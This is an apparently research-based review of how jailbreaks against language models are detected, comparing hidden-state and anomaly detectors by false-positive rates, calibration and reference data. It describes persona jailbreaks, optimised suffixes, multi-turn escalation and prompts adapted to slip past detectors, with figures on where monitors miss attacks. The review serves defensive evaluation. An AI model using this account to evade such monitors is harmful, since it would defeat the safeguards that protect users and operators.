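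Adding this comparison to JailDAM raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 on a harder mixture of datasets, which included a type of attack it hadn't been trained on. The detection rate rose from 71% to 93%, while the false-positive rate fell only from 27% to 24%, so most of the benefit came from catching more attacks. A version that uses LLaVA's hidden states and Mahalanobis distances caught 97% of attacks with 15% false positives. On Qwen2.5-VL, it caught 98% with 24% false positives. The comparison helps, but these false-positive rates are no better than LCF's, and the method needs examples of malicious inputs. MTK's ranks are based on a similar comparison, which uses openly harmful requests but no jailbreaks.

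### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on harmless prompts that contain words associated with crime or violence. A user might ask how to bake a bomb-shaped cake, or which shoplifting methods a shopkeeper should look out for. On Llama 2, MTK flagged 2% of these prompts at a threshold where it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. A detector that reacted mainly to alarming vocabulary would have flagged a far larger share of these prompts than of ordinary ones.

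The result is less impressive because 200 of MTK's harmless references are prompts of this type. Zhang and colleagues name OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, as their source of such prompts, so the references and the test prompts probably came from the same collection. The alarming prompts would then be familiar text, which could explain why MTK flagged them less often than ordinary ones.

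For comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold for their middle-layer probe on general instructions alone. The probe flagged 15% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, about eight times the rate on the calibration collection. Their study used a different model and a stricter threshold than Zhang and colleagues, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 15% and 2% to MTK's reference bank. Still, adding harmless examples of a known problem type is easy, and the MTK result suggests that it may work.

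The alarming-word test covers harmless requests that sound harmful, but none ask the model to play a character. An operator could add harmless role-play prompts to MTK's bank in the same way, then test it on role-play prompts from another source.

### The Assistant Axis: a measure of role-play

Instead of asking how unusual a prompt is, a detector could ask whether the model has stopped behaving like its usual self. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the hidden states of three open models that comes close to measuring this. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all larger than the ones in the LCF and MTK tests. The method works as follows:

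1. They wrote a list of 275 roles with the help of another language model. The roles range from consultant and teacher to ghost and pirate.
2. For each role, they combined five instructions to play it with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They also collected answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role.
3. A judging model picked out the answers that fully stayed in character.
4. They averaged the hidden states across the tokens of these answers to get one point per role, and did the same for the ordinary answers.
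5. They subtracted the average of the role points from the ordinary point. The result is the Assistant Axis.

Lu and colleagues found a similar axis on all three models when they looked for the direction in which the roles themselves differ most, so the axis isn't just a product of this subtraction. That direction had consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other.

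For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers, ordinary answers average (4, 2), and answers in character average (1, −2). The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling it to a length of 1. A hidden state's position on the axis is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The average is therefore 4 for ordinary answers and −1 for answers in character. An answer at (2, 1) has a position of 2, which is between the two averages, so it is partly in character.

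An answer at (8, −1) is a straight-line distance of 5 from the ordinary average, so a distance-based score would rate it as highly unusual. But its position on the axis is exactly 4, the same as an ordinary answer's, because the difference between them has nothing to do with playing a character. This makes the axis more specific than LCF, although it would not help against an optimised suffix that works without role-play.

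### What the axis reveals about jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply and then ask it a harmful question. These succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the hidden states towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the success rate, and pushing them the other way increased it slightly, so the axis has some causal influence on whether these jailbreaks work.

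In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as an information broker who assists with insider trading. The model's position on the axis started far from the assistant end, then returned to the normal range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. At that point, Qwen failed to refuse the next harmful question in about half of repeated trials, so a detector that relied on the axis could miss a successful jailbreak.

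The more serious limitation is that a threshold on the axis can flag harmless role-play. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer one question in character and then asked it a harmful question. Across the three models, the correlation between the first answer's position on the axis and the rate of harmful second answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the ordinary assistant, so a threshold would flag both, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

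Models can drift away from the assistant end of the axis without role-play. In simulated conversations, they did so when users discussed emotional problems or asked about AI consciousness, but stayed near it when users wanted help with coding or writing. Some of the conversations with drift became harmful, with a model encouraging a user's isolation or delusions. But a detector that blocked every conversation with drift would also block people who wanted support.

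Lu and colleagues suggest the axis as a live monitor but leave this to future work. They instead tested activation capping, which limits how far the model can move. With h as the hidden state, v as the axis scaled to length 1, and τ as the lowest position allowed, capping changes h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h on the axis. The formula raises that position to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. In the example, with τ at 3, the answer at (2, 1) moves to (2.6, 1.8).

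Capping several middle-to-late layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The jailbreaks initially succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit based on results from these same evaluations, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new jailbreaks.

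Capping has a practical advantage over blocking for users whose role-play is harmless. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role in the insider-trading conversation, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused the harmful questions. Performance barely changed on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these benchmarks measures how well the model writes fiction or stays in character, the abilities that a limit on role-play would be most likely to damage.

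## How do thresholds and reference data change the rates?

A detection rate depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold and, for detectors such as MTK, which examples are in the reference bank. These choices can matter more than the choice of detector. On Llama 2, MTK detects 96.5% of attacks on average when the threshold is set using curated instructions, but only 57.0% when it is set using real users' prompts.

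### Why LCF missed its 10% target

Min and colleagues set LCF's threshold to flag 10% of harmless prompts, but it flagged 13% to 22% of those in the jailbreak tests. They attribute this to the small calibration set. With only 200 prompts, the threshold depends on about 20 high scores, so it can easily be too low by chance.

Chance probably explains only part of the excess. Setting the threshold on 200 prompts gives a false-positive rate with a standard deviation of about two percentage points around the target, and measuring that rate on another 200 or so prompts adds a similar error. The combined standard deviation is about three points, so chance could easily produce a rate of 13%, but 22% is four standard deviations above the 10% target. Random errors should fall below the target about as often as above it, but LCF's rate was above it in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests and all eight prompt-injection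 tests. That is strikingly one-sided, even though many of these tests probably share harmless prompts and so aren't independent.

The rest may arise because the calibration prompts are measured against means and standard deviations computed from those same prompts. If the hidden-state values are normally distributed, a new harmless prompt's distance at each layer will be about 1% larger on average than a calibration prompt's. The effect on the false-positive rate depends on how tightly the distances cluster, which Min and colleagues don't report. An operator could avoid the problem by setting the threshold on a second group of harmless prompts not used in the earlier steps.

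### What false positives cost when attacks are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, 10 of which are DAN prompts. At LCF's rates on Llama-3 (92% detection and 13% false positives), the detector would flag about 9 of the DAN prompts and 1,299 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 142 would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of attacks in the traffic, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

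share of flags that are correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising LCF's detection rate to 100% would add less than one correct flag in this example. The next table keeps detection at 92% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
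|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 9 | 1,299 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |

The lower rows are too optimistic, because a stricter threshold would also catch fewer DAN prompts. The rate of one attack per 1,000 prompts is also invented, and the true share will differ between services.

This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many attacks. Zhang and colleagues evaluated MTK on equal numbers of harmless prompts and jailbreaks. With that mixture, 88% of flags would be correct at LCF's rates on Llama-3, compared with 0.7% in the example.

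### Thresholds from curated instructions fail on real prompts

The most thorough study of thresholds is the evaluation by Tehabsim and colleagues, which covers MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect, a linear probe and windowed perplexity on four models and twelve attack sets. They write a detector's decision as:

flag x if s(x; R) > τ(R, C)

Here s is the score of prompt x, R is the reference data, C is the calibration set and τ is the threshold. Changing C moves only the threshold, while changing R can change the scores of both attacks and harmless prompts.

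They based the curated threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions from the company Databricks. They then measured false positives on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts to a chatbot. All the thresholds had a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
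| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's threshold flagged 2.3 to 5.4 times as many harmless prompts as intended when those prompts differed from the curated Dolly prompts. On Dolly prompts outside the calibration set, MTK's false-positive rate on Llama 2 stayed close to 5%, and it caught 92.9% of GCG prompts, near the 95% that Zhang and colleagues report.

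Sampling error can't explain most of these results. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. They also drew calibration sets from ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, and the resulting thresholds gave fewer false positives than the Dolly threshold.

For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause is that 300 of the 800 harmless references also come from Dolly. New Dolly prompts resemble these references and get low scores, so a threshold based on them is too low for other text. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference bank and still exceeded its target on every model. Much of the rest is probably because real users' prompts are odd.

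The Dolly thresholds also produced false-positive rates above the target in 19 of 20 cases on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. An automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless, so some of the flagged prompts could be attacks, but removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference. Thresholds from either real-user collection came closer to the target on the other collection than the Dolly thresholds did, but still didn't match it exactly.

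This is a concern for LCF because Min and colleagues used instruction examples both to calibrate it and to measure its false positives. Its false-positive rate on real users' prompts could be well above 13% to 22%, but nobody has published that measurement.

A much larger calibration set doesn't solve the problem if it comes from the wrong sources. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) built a detector that finds a prompt's nearest labelled examples at several layers and averages the share that are malicious. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set of more than 15,000. On new test data, the detector flagged 6% of harmless text and no harmless images with Gemma-3, and 0.5% of harmless text and 11% of harmless images with Phi-3.5.

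Most of the false positives on Gemma-3 came from two collections, one of them Dolly. A detector can therefore flag prompts as malicious even when they come from a source that MTK scores as unusually normal, so an operator can't rely on one standard collection of harmless prompts to calibrate every detector.

### What recalibration does to detection

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts, which produced the MTK detection rates in the earlier sections. This brought MTK's false-positive rate close to the 5% target on all four models, but MTK caught fewer attacks. The table gives the results for Llama 2. Average detection is the mean rate across the twelve attack sets.

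| Detector | False positives, Dolly threshold | Average detection, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Average detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

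MTK seems to beat GradSafe by 19 percentage points with the Dolly thresholds, but GradSafe leads by about 13 with the ToxicChat thresholds. MTK looked better with the Dolly thresholds largely because its threshold allowed three times as many false positives.

The averages are a rough guide because they give every attack set the same weight. Three of the twelve sets contain persuasion prompts, and together these 100 prompts make up a quarter of the average, while the 80 in-the-wild prompts make up a twelfth. MTK still catches 96% of the in-the-wild prompts on Llama 2 after recalibration. An operator who cares mainly about DAN-style attacks therefore loses much less detection than the fall in the average from 96.5% to 57.0% suggests.

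### Results at a 1% target

A 5% false-positive rate is still too high for most chatbots that block flagged prompts, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with a 1% target.

| Average detection at a 1% target | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
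| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

None of the internal detectors averaged a detection rate above 41.6% on any model. If a detector matched this best rate and met its 1% false-positive target exactly, it would catch about four of the 10 attacks among 10,000 prompts and flag about 100 harmless prompts.

At the 1% false-positive target, the linear probe did best on three of the four models, although it is far simpler than MTK and is trained on the same 1,600 reference prompts. MTK did best only on Vicuna, where its actual false-positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the probe. At the 5% target, MTK had the higher average detection rate on every model except Llama 2.

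Thresholds this strict are also hard to set accurately. A 1% threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores when there are 1,000 calibration prompts, and would depend on only the top two with the 200 prompts that LCF uses.

Tehabsim and colleagues don't report how many DAN-style prompts the detectors catch at a 1% target. They give only the average and the rate for SAA, the attack with an optimised suffix. The in-the-wild rate could be well above the average, as it is at a 5% target.

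The evaluation has limits beyond its small, older models and the adapted versions of HiddenDetect and GradSafe. ToxicChat may not resemble a particular company's chatbot traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks, with no attempt to evade detection, and their statistical uncertainty estimates don't cover new types of jailbreak. Several of these limits could make the detectors look better than they would be in use, so they don't weaken the main finding about strict thresholds.

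### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

MTK has an average AUROC of 0.962 on Llama 3 but catches only 17.4% of attacks at the 1% target. AUROC can be high even when this detection rate is low because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that flag half of all harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues cite research on privacy attacks by Carlini and colleagues, who objected to AUROC for this reason and preferred detection rates at low false-positive rates.

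On Llama 2, MTK catches 11.4% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flags 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly lower threshold that flags 7.6% of harmless prompts, it catches all SAA prompts. The harmless test set has 500 prompts, so the lower threshold flags only 11 more of them.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. A detector that caught nothing below a 6% false-positive rate and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.94. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama 2 is 0.942, so its curve is close to this extreme case. The SAA prompts have very similar scores, most of them just below the threshold.

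If attack and harmless scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a detection rate of about 73% at 5.4% false positives. The actual rate was 11.4%, so AUROC alone is an unreliable way to estimate detection. Detection can also be higher than predicted. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt at the 5% target, more than the same assumptions would predict from its AUROC of 0.981, but it caught only 0.2% at the 1% target.

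An operator can fix the misses on Llama 2 by lowering the threshold, but this adds about 220 false flags per 10,000 prompts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common SAA is. Lowering the threshold is less practical on Llama 3, where the AUROC of 0.918 means that, on average, about 8% of harmless prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. It would not work for HiddenDetect on Llama 3, which gives most SAA prompts lower scores than harmless ones and so needs a different score.

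### Changing the reference bank

MTK's reference bank is a sample, and another sample can give very different results. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which determine the bank, the test prompts and the Isolation Forest. The average AUROC changed little, but detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The range was the same when they redrew only the bank. In every run, MTK also caught less than 20% of at least one attack set of 50 or more prompts at the 5% target.

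The seeds in MTK's released settings gave unusually good results. They ranked second of 50 by average AUROC on Llama 2 and first on the other three models. Seeds chosen without regard to performance would almost never rank this high on all four. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how Zhang and colleagues chose the seeds, but recommend that researchers report results for several banks.

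To see whether particular references cause particular results, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They refitted the forest and reset the 5% threshold each time, then averaged the results over three banks.

| Model | SAA, original bank | SAA, control | SAA, SAA-like examples | Other attacks, original bank | Other attacks, control | Other attacks, SAA-like examples |
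|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

Adding the SAA-like examples to the reference data raised SAA detection on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%. For an SAA prompt, these examples presumably rank ahead of the harmless ones, which raises the prompt's average ranks and makes it stand out.

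Other attacks became harder to detect, with their average detection rate on Llama 3 falling from 78.5% to 72.7%. This cancelled most of the gain, so the average across all twelve attack sets rose by only about three points, from 72% to 75%. Adding windowed perplexity to MTK would raise the Llama 3 average more, without needing any examples of SAA.

On Mistral, MTK caught fewer SAA prompts after the change, and its detection rate for the other attacks fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The control accounts for only about five percentage points of this drop. Mistral may place the SAA-like references close to ordinary harmless prompts, which would raise those prompts' anomaly scores and push the threshold up, but Tehabsim and colleagues did not establish the cause.

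A few faulty references can raise the AUROC for SAA. Three of the harmful references for Llama 2 have formatting errors, and these often rank close to SAA prompts. Across the 50 banks for that model, those with more of these faulty references tended to have a higher AUROC for SAA (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing the faulty references with ordinary ones lowered it. The faulty references had little effect on detection at the 5% target, and Tehabsim and colleagues studied them only on Llama 2.

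An operator who adds harmless role-play prompts to MTK's bank to reduce false positives should therefore retest every jailbreak family, not only role-play. Given the results on Mistral and Llama 3, the operator should probably also repeat the test for each model.

### False-positive rates in deployed systems

The clearest published figures for a commercial chatbot come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained to block conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations tested. According to Anthropic's blog post of the same name, this increase was not statistically significant.

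In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the flag rate to 0.05% of real traffic. They measured this by running the new system in the background without letting it block anything. Some flags may have been correct, so the share of harmless traffic flagged was probably no higher than this.

These rates are far below those of LCF and MTK, but the systems have different purposes. Anthropic's classifiers are trained on labelled examples to detect a narrow range of dangerous content, so they wouldn't necessarily flag a DAN prompt that asks for something else. An anomaly score is meant to detect any kind of attack without labelled jailbreaks, so many more harmless prompts can trigger false alarms.

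A second-hand report, The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, gives a much higher figure. According to the report, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on this newer model trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The figure includes correct triggers, and a session can contain many prompts, so it isn't a false-positive rate. A safeguard that triggered independently on 0.1% of prompts would trigger at least once in about 5% of 50-prompt sessions.

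Anthropic's new system keeps its flag rate low partly by checking suspicious conversations twice. A linear probe on Claude's hidden states screens all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only what the probe flags. The probe can therefore flag many harmless conversations without blocking users. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The final system adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

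An anomaly score could serve as the first stage in the same way. In the example with 10,000 prompts, LCF would pass about 1,308 to a second classifier. If that classifier detected 95% of the DAN prompts it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the system would catch about 9 of the 10 DAN prompts with 13 false flags instead of 1,299. These rates are invented, and 1% may be hard to achieve because the harmless prompts that reach the second stage are the ones LCF scored as most unusual.

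## How do new and altered jailbreaks escape detection, and what helps?

The detection rates so far come from fixed collections of published attacks, but attackers keep changing their prompts. A jailbreak can escape detection because it appeared after the operator set up the detector, it resembles an ordinary request, or the attacker adapted it to the detector. Regular retraining handles gradual changes in hand-written jailbreaks well. There is much less evidence that any defence works reliably against jailbreaks that resemble ordinary requests or against attackers who know the detector.

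### Jailbreaks that change over time

The best evidence on how jailbreaks change over time is the dataset by Piet and colleagues, which covers ten months of 2023. Its harmless prompts are real messages to a chatbot, but most of its jailbreak prompts are simulated. For each day, the team drew ten jailbreaks from 76 exploits on a sharing website, favouring those with many votes or a fast-rising vote count, and added a different harmful request to each. This produced about 3,000 prompts. Most of the other 900 jailbreak prompts came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

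The detector is a small Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned as a classifier. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut its miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better.

This works when a new exploit resembles older ones closely enough for the classifier to label most copies correctly. Those copies then become training examples for the next version of the classifier. The simulation probably makes the task easier than in practice. With 3,000 prompts from 76 exploits, each exploit appears about 39 times on average, so many later prompts repeat text already in the training data.

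Self-labelling also depends on having enough human labels at the start. With one week of initial human labels instead of a month, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when humans provided the labels throughout. Monthly retraining caught 95.6%, barely more than the 95.5% caught without retraining.

Self-labelling did not help a version that left the language model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-labelling lowered the detection rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. This version is the most like a probe on hidden states, so self-labelling may not suit such detectors.

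An anomaly score such as LCF doesn't learn from past jailbreaks, so new ones don't make it outdated in the same way. But its calibration set can become outdated as users turn to new subjects or the operator updates the model. Recalibrating only on unflagged prompts would increase the share of harmless prompts flagged each time. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of harmless prompts, and the operator discards those and sets a new threshold to flag 5% of the rest. The new threshold flags 9.75% of all harmless prompts, and a third round would bring this to 14.3%.

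Calibrating on all recent traffic is safer when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a threshold that flags 5% of all prompts flags at least 4.9% of the harmless ones.

### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, for jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It tests whether the text around a request also makes a model answer other harmful requests:

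1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the suspected exploit from its payload.
3. The system combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends the results to Mistral-7B.
4. The moderation tool classifies the ten answers. The system flags the exploit if they contain at least five types of harm.

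Counting types of harm, rather than harmful answers, avoids a common error. Some long prompts are so closely tied to their original request that the model answers it whatever the new request is. All ten answers then contain the same type of harm, so the count is one. If the model refuses all the new requests, the count is zero. A high count therefore means that the exploit works with many different requests.

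Active monitoring, unlike an anomaly score, measures whether the prompt changes which requests the model answers. Unfamiliar but harmless text should rarely do that, so it should rarely cause false positives. The false positives that Piet and colleagues describe have other causes, such as harmful requests that Mistral answers even without a jailbreak.

At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts. The rates differ because only prompts that produce harmful output get past the first step. About 85% of attempts must therefore have produced harmful output (81.5/95.9). Of every 1,000 attempts, about 150 stop at the first step and the later steps miss another 35.

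Many of those 150 attempts did no harm because the model refused. Others worked but carried a mild payload, or produced a harmful answer that the moderation tool failed to flag. Piet and colleagues accept these misses because a popular exploit will soon reappear with another payload.

Active monitoring needs the chatbot's answer and then ten more answers from Mistral, so an operator can't use it to block a prompt before the chatbot answers. It is mainly useful for alerting analysts to new exploits, which they can add to the classifier's training data.

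Piet and colleagues also tested both methods on AutoDAN and GCG, two attacks missing from their dataset:

| Result | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that produced harmful output | 77% | 74% |
| Active monitoring, all prompts | 40% | 59% |
| Active monitoring, prompts with harmful output | 51% | 79% |
| Retrained classifier, all prompts | 9% | 12% |
| Retrained classifier, prompts with harmful output | 10% | 14% |

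The classifier missed about nine in ten of these prompts, despite catching 99.7% of the jailbreaks in its own dataset. An operator therefore can't infer much about how a classifier will do on a new family from ten months of high accuracy on hand-written jailbreaks. Active monitoring caught four to five times as many of these prompts as the classifier did. Piet and colleagues think it missed the rest because its second step has trouble isolating an exploit that is partly nonsense.

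These rates are less certain than they look because the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts use only 32 different attack texts, and the 1,200 GCG prompts use 24.

Unseen families are also where anomaly scores have the most to offer, although MTK's detection rate for AutoDAN varied widely between models.

### Requests with ordinary-looking framing

Some jailbreaks present a harmful request as fiction, research or professional advice, without using stock phrases or gibberish. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the prompt presents it). The paper's detector, FrameShield, computes an anomaly score from the framing, so that it can recognise an attack even when the goal is new.

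Separating a prompt's goal from its framing requires some prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and others that share a framing but differ in goal. GPT-4.1 generated these variations from existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The collection has 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and about 89,000 with the same framing.

They then trained a small network, ReDAct, that turns a hidden state into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training makes the goal lists similar for prompts that share a goal, and does the same for framing. It also penalises overlap between the two lists and requires them to contain enough information together to reconstruct the hidden state.

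FrameShield uses about 1,200 harmless prompts to establish how framing lists normally vary. It rescales the lists so that every direction has the same spread, then removes the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variation. The score is the squared length of what remains. If a rescaled list is (4, 1, 2) and harmless prompts varied mainly in the first number before rescaling, FrameShield drops the 4 and the score is 1² + 2² = 5. This way, it ignores the most common differences between harmless framings. The threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless scores.

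One version of FrameShield uses the model's final layer. The other uses whichever layer in the deeper half of the model best separates 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones. The table compares the accuracy of both versions with that of JBShield, the detector that learns from labelled jailbreaks. For the "new goals" columns, Farzam and colleagues left whole categories of goal, such as fraud, out of the harmless reference set.

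| Model | JBShield | Final layer | Final layer, new goals | Chosen layer | Chosen layer, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
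| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The chosen-layer version beat JBShield on every model, with an average accuracy of 0.81 against 0.67. On new goals, its average fell to 0.74, and its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.94 to 0.65. The final-layer version's average barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72.

A score that depended only on framing shouldn't get worse when the goals change, so the framing lists probably still contain information about goals. ReDAct's own results support this, since on Llama-3-8B the goal explains 18% of the variation in the framing lists and framing explains 22%.

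Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Farzam and colleagues made harmless test prompts by putting innocent goals into jailbreak framings, and a score based purely on framing couldn't tell these prompts from jailbreaks. They resemble the harmless role-play that nobody has tested with LCF. A separate false-positive rate for them would be very useful, but the paper gives only overall results.

Those overall results are also hard to interpret. On Llama 2, FrameShield's final-layer version has an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. If accuracy has its usual meaning and the test had equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, it caught about 98% of the jailbreaks but also flagged about 80% of the harmless prompts. If "accuracy" is really a detection rate, as it seems to be in the original JBShield paper, it caught 58% of the jailbreaks and flagged about 8% of the harmless prompts. FrameShield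 may well be better than JBShield on this kind of prompt, but these figures don't show how many attacks it would catch at a false-positive rate acceptable to an operator.

### Conversations that escalate over several turns

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages, each only slightly more specific than the last. If the detector scores each message separately, they may all fall below the threshold.

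Scoring the whole conversation after each message is better, but a long conversation may score high simply because the calibration set contains only single prompts. An operator would need to calibrate the detector on harmless conversations of similar length.

A trajectory score combines scores over time, so it can respond to a moderate rise that persists. Suppose 5% of harmless messages score above a threshold of 2.2, and 20% score above 1.5. Three messages that score 1.6, 1.8 and 1.7 all stay below the threshold, but a rule that flags three consecutive scores above 1.5 would catch them. If the scores of harmless messages were independent, only 0.8% of runs of three would trigger this rule (0.2³). The real rate would be higher, because messages in one conversation tend to share a subject.

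The score also needs to cover enough earlier messages. In the insider-trading conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, the model's position on the Assistant Axis returned to normal before the next harmful request. A rule that uses only the last few messages could miss an attack like this.

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a trajectory score to the tokens of a single reply. They found that the model's hidden states often look harmless at the end of a jailbreak prompt, but move towards those of malicious instructions as the model writes its reply. This happened almost immediately on Vicuna-7B and only after about 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

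At eight layers, TrajGuard measures how much closer each new hidden state is to malicious instructions than to harmless ones. It averages these values over the latest eight tokens and across the layers, then blends the result with the previous score:

new score = α · latest average + (1 − α) · previous score

A smaller α gives earlier tokens more influence. If the score stays above its threshold for three consecutive tokens, TrajGuard pauses the reply and has the same language model judge whether the text so far is harmful. A verdict of "safe" resets the score and lets the reply continue.

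Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95% across 12 attacks, with fewer than 1.5% false positives. The defence rate seems to be the share of attacks that ended without a harmful answer, so it probably includes some that the model would have refused anyway.

The results suggest that a detector that follows the model's reply could catch a conversation that escalates slowly. However harmless the messages look, the model eventually has to write the harmful answer, and the detector could stop it partway through. The results don't measure detection across turns, though, because each trajectory covers one reply.

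### Attacks adapted to the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can adjust a prompt to lower its score. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, with thresholds meant to give 5% false positives. HiddenDetect caught 4% of the adapted prompts on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna, while MTK caught 76% and 85%, respectively.

MTK's designers ran this test themselves, and their 85% is probably too optimistic for real use. They set the threshold using Dolly prompts, which makes it too low for real users' prompts, and a higher threshold would catch fewer attacks. With a threshold set using real users' prompts, MTK missed nearly all SAA prompts on Vicuna, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to MTK. The adapted prompts may therefore not have been the hardest for MTK to detect.

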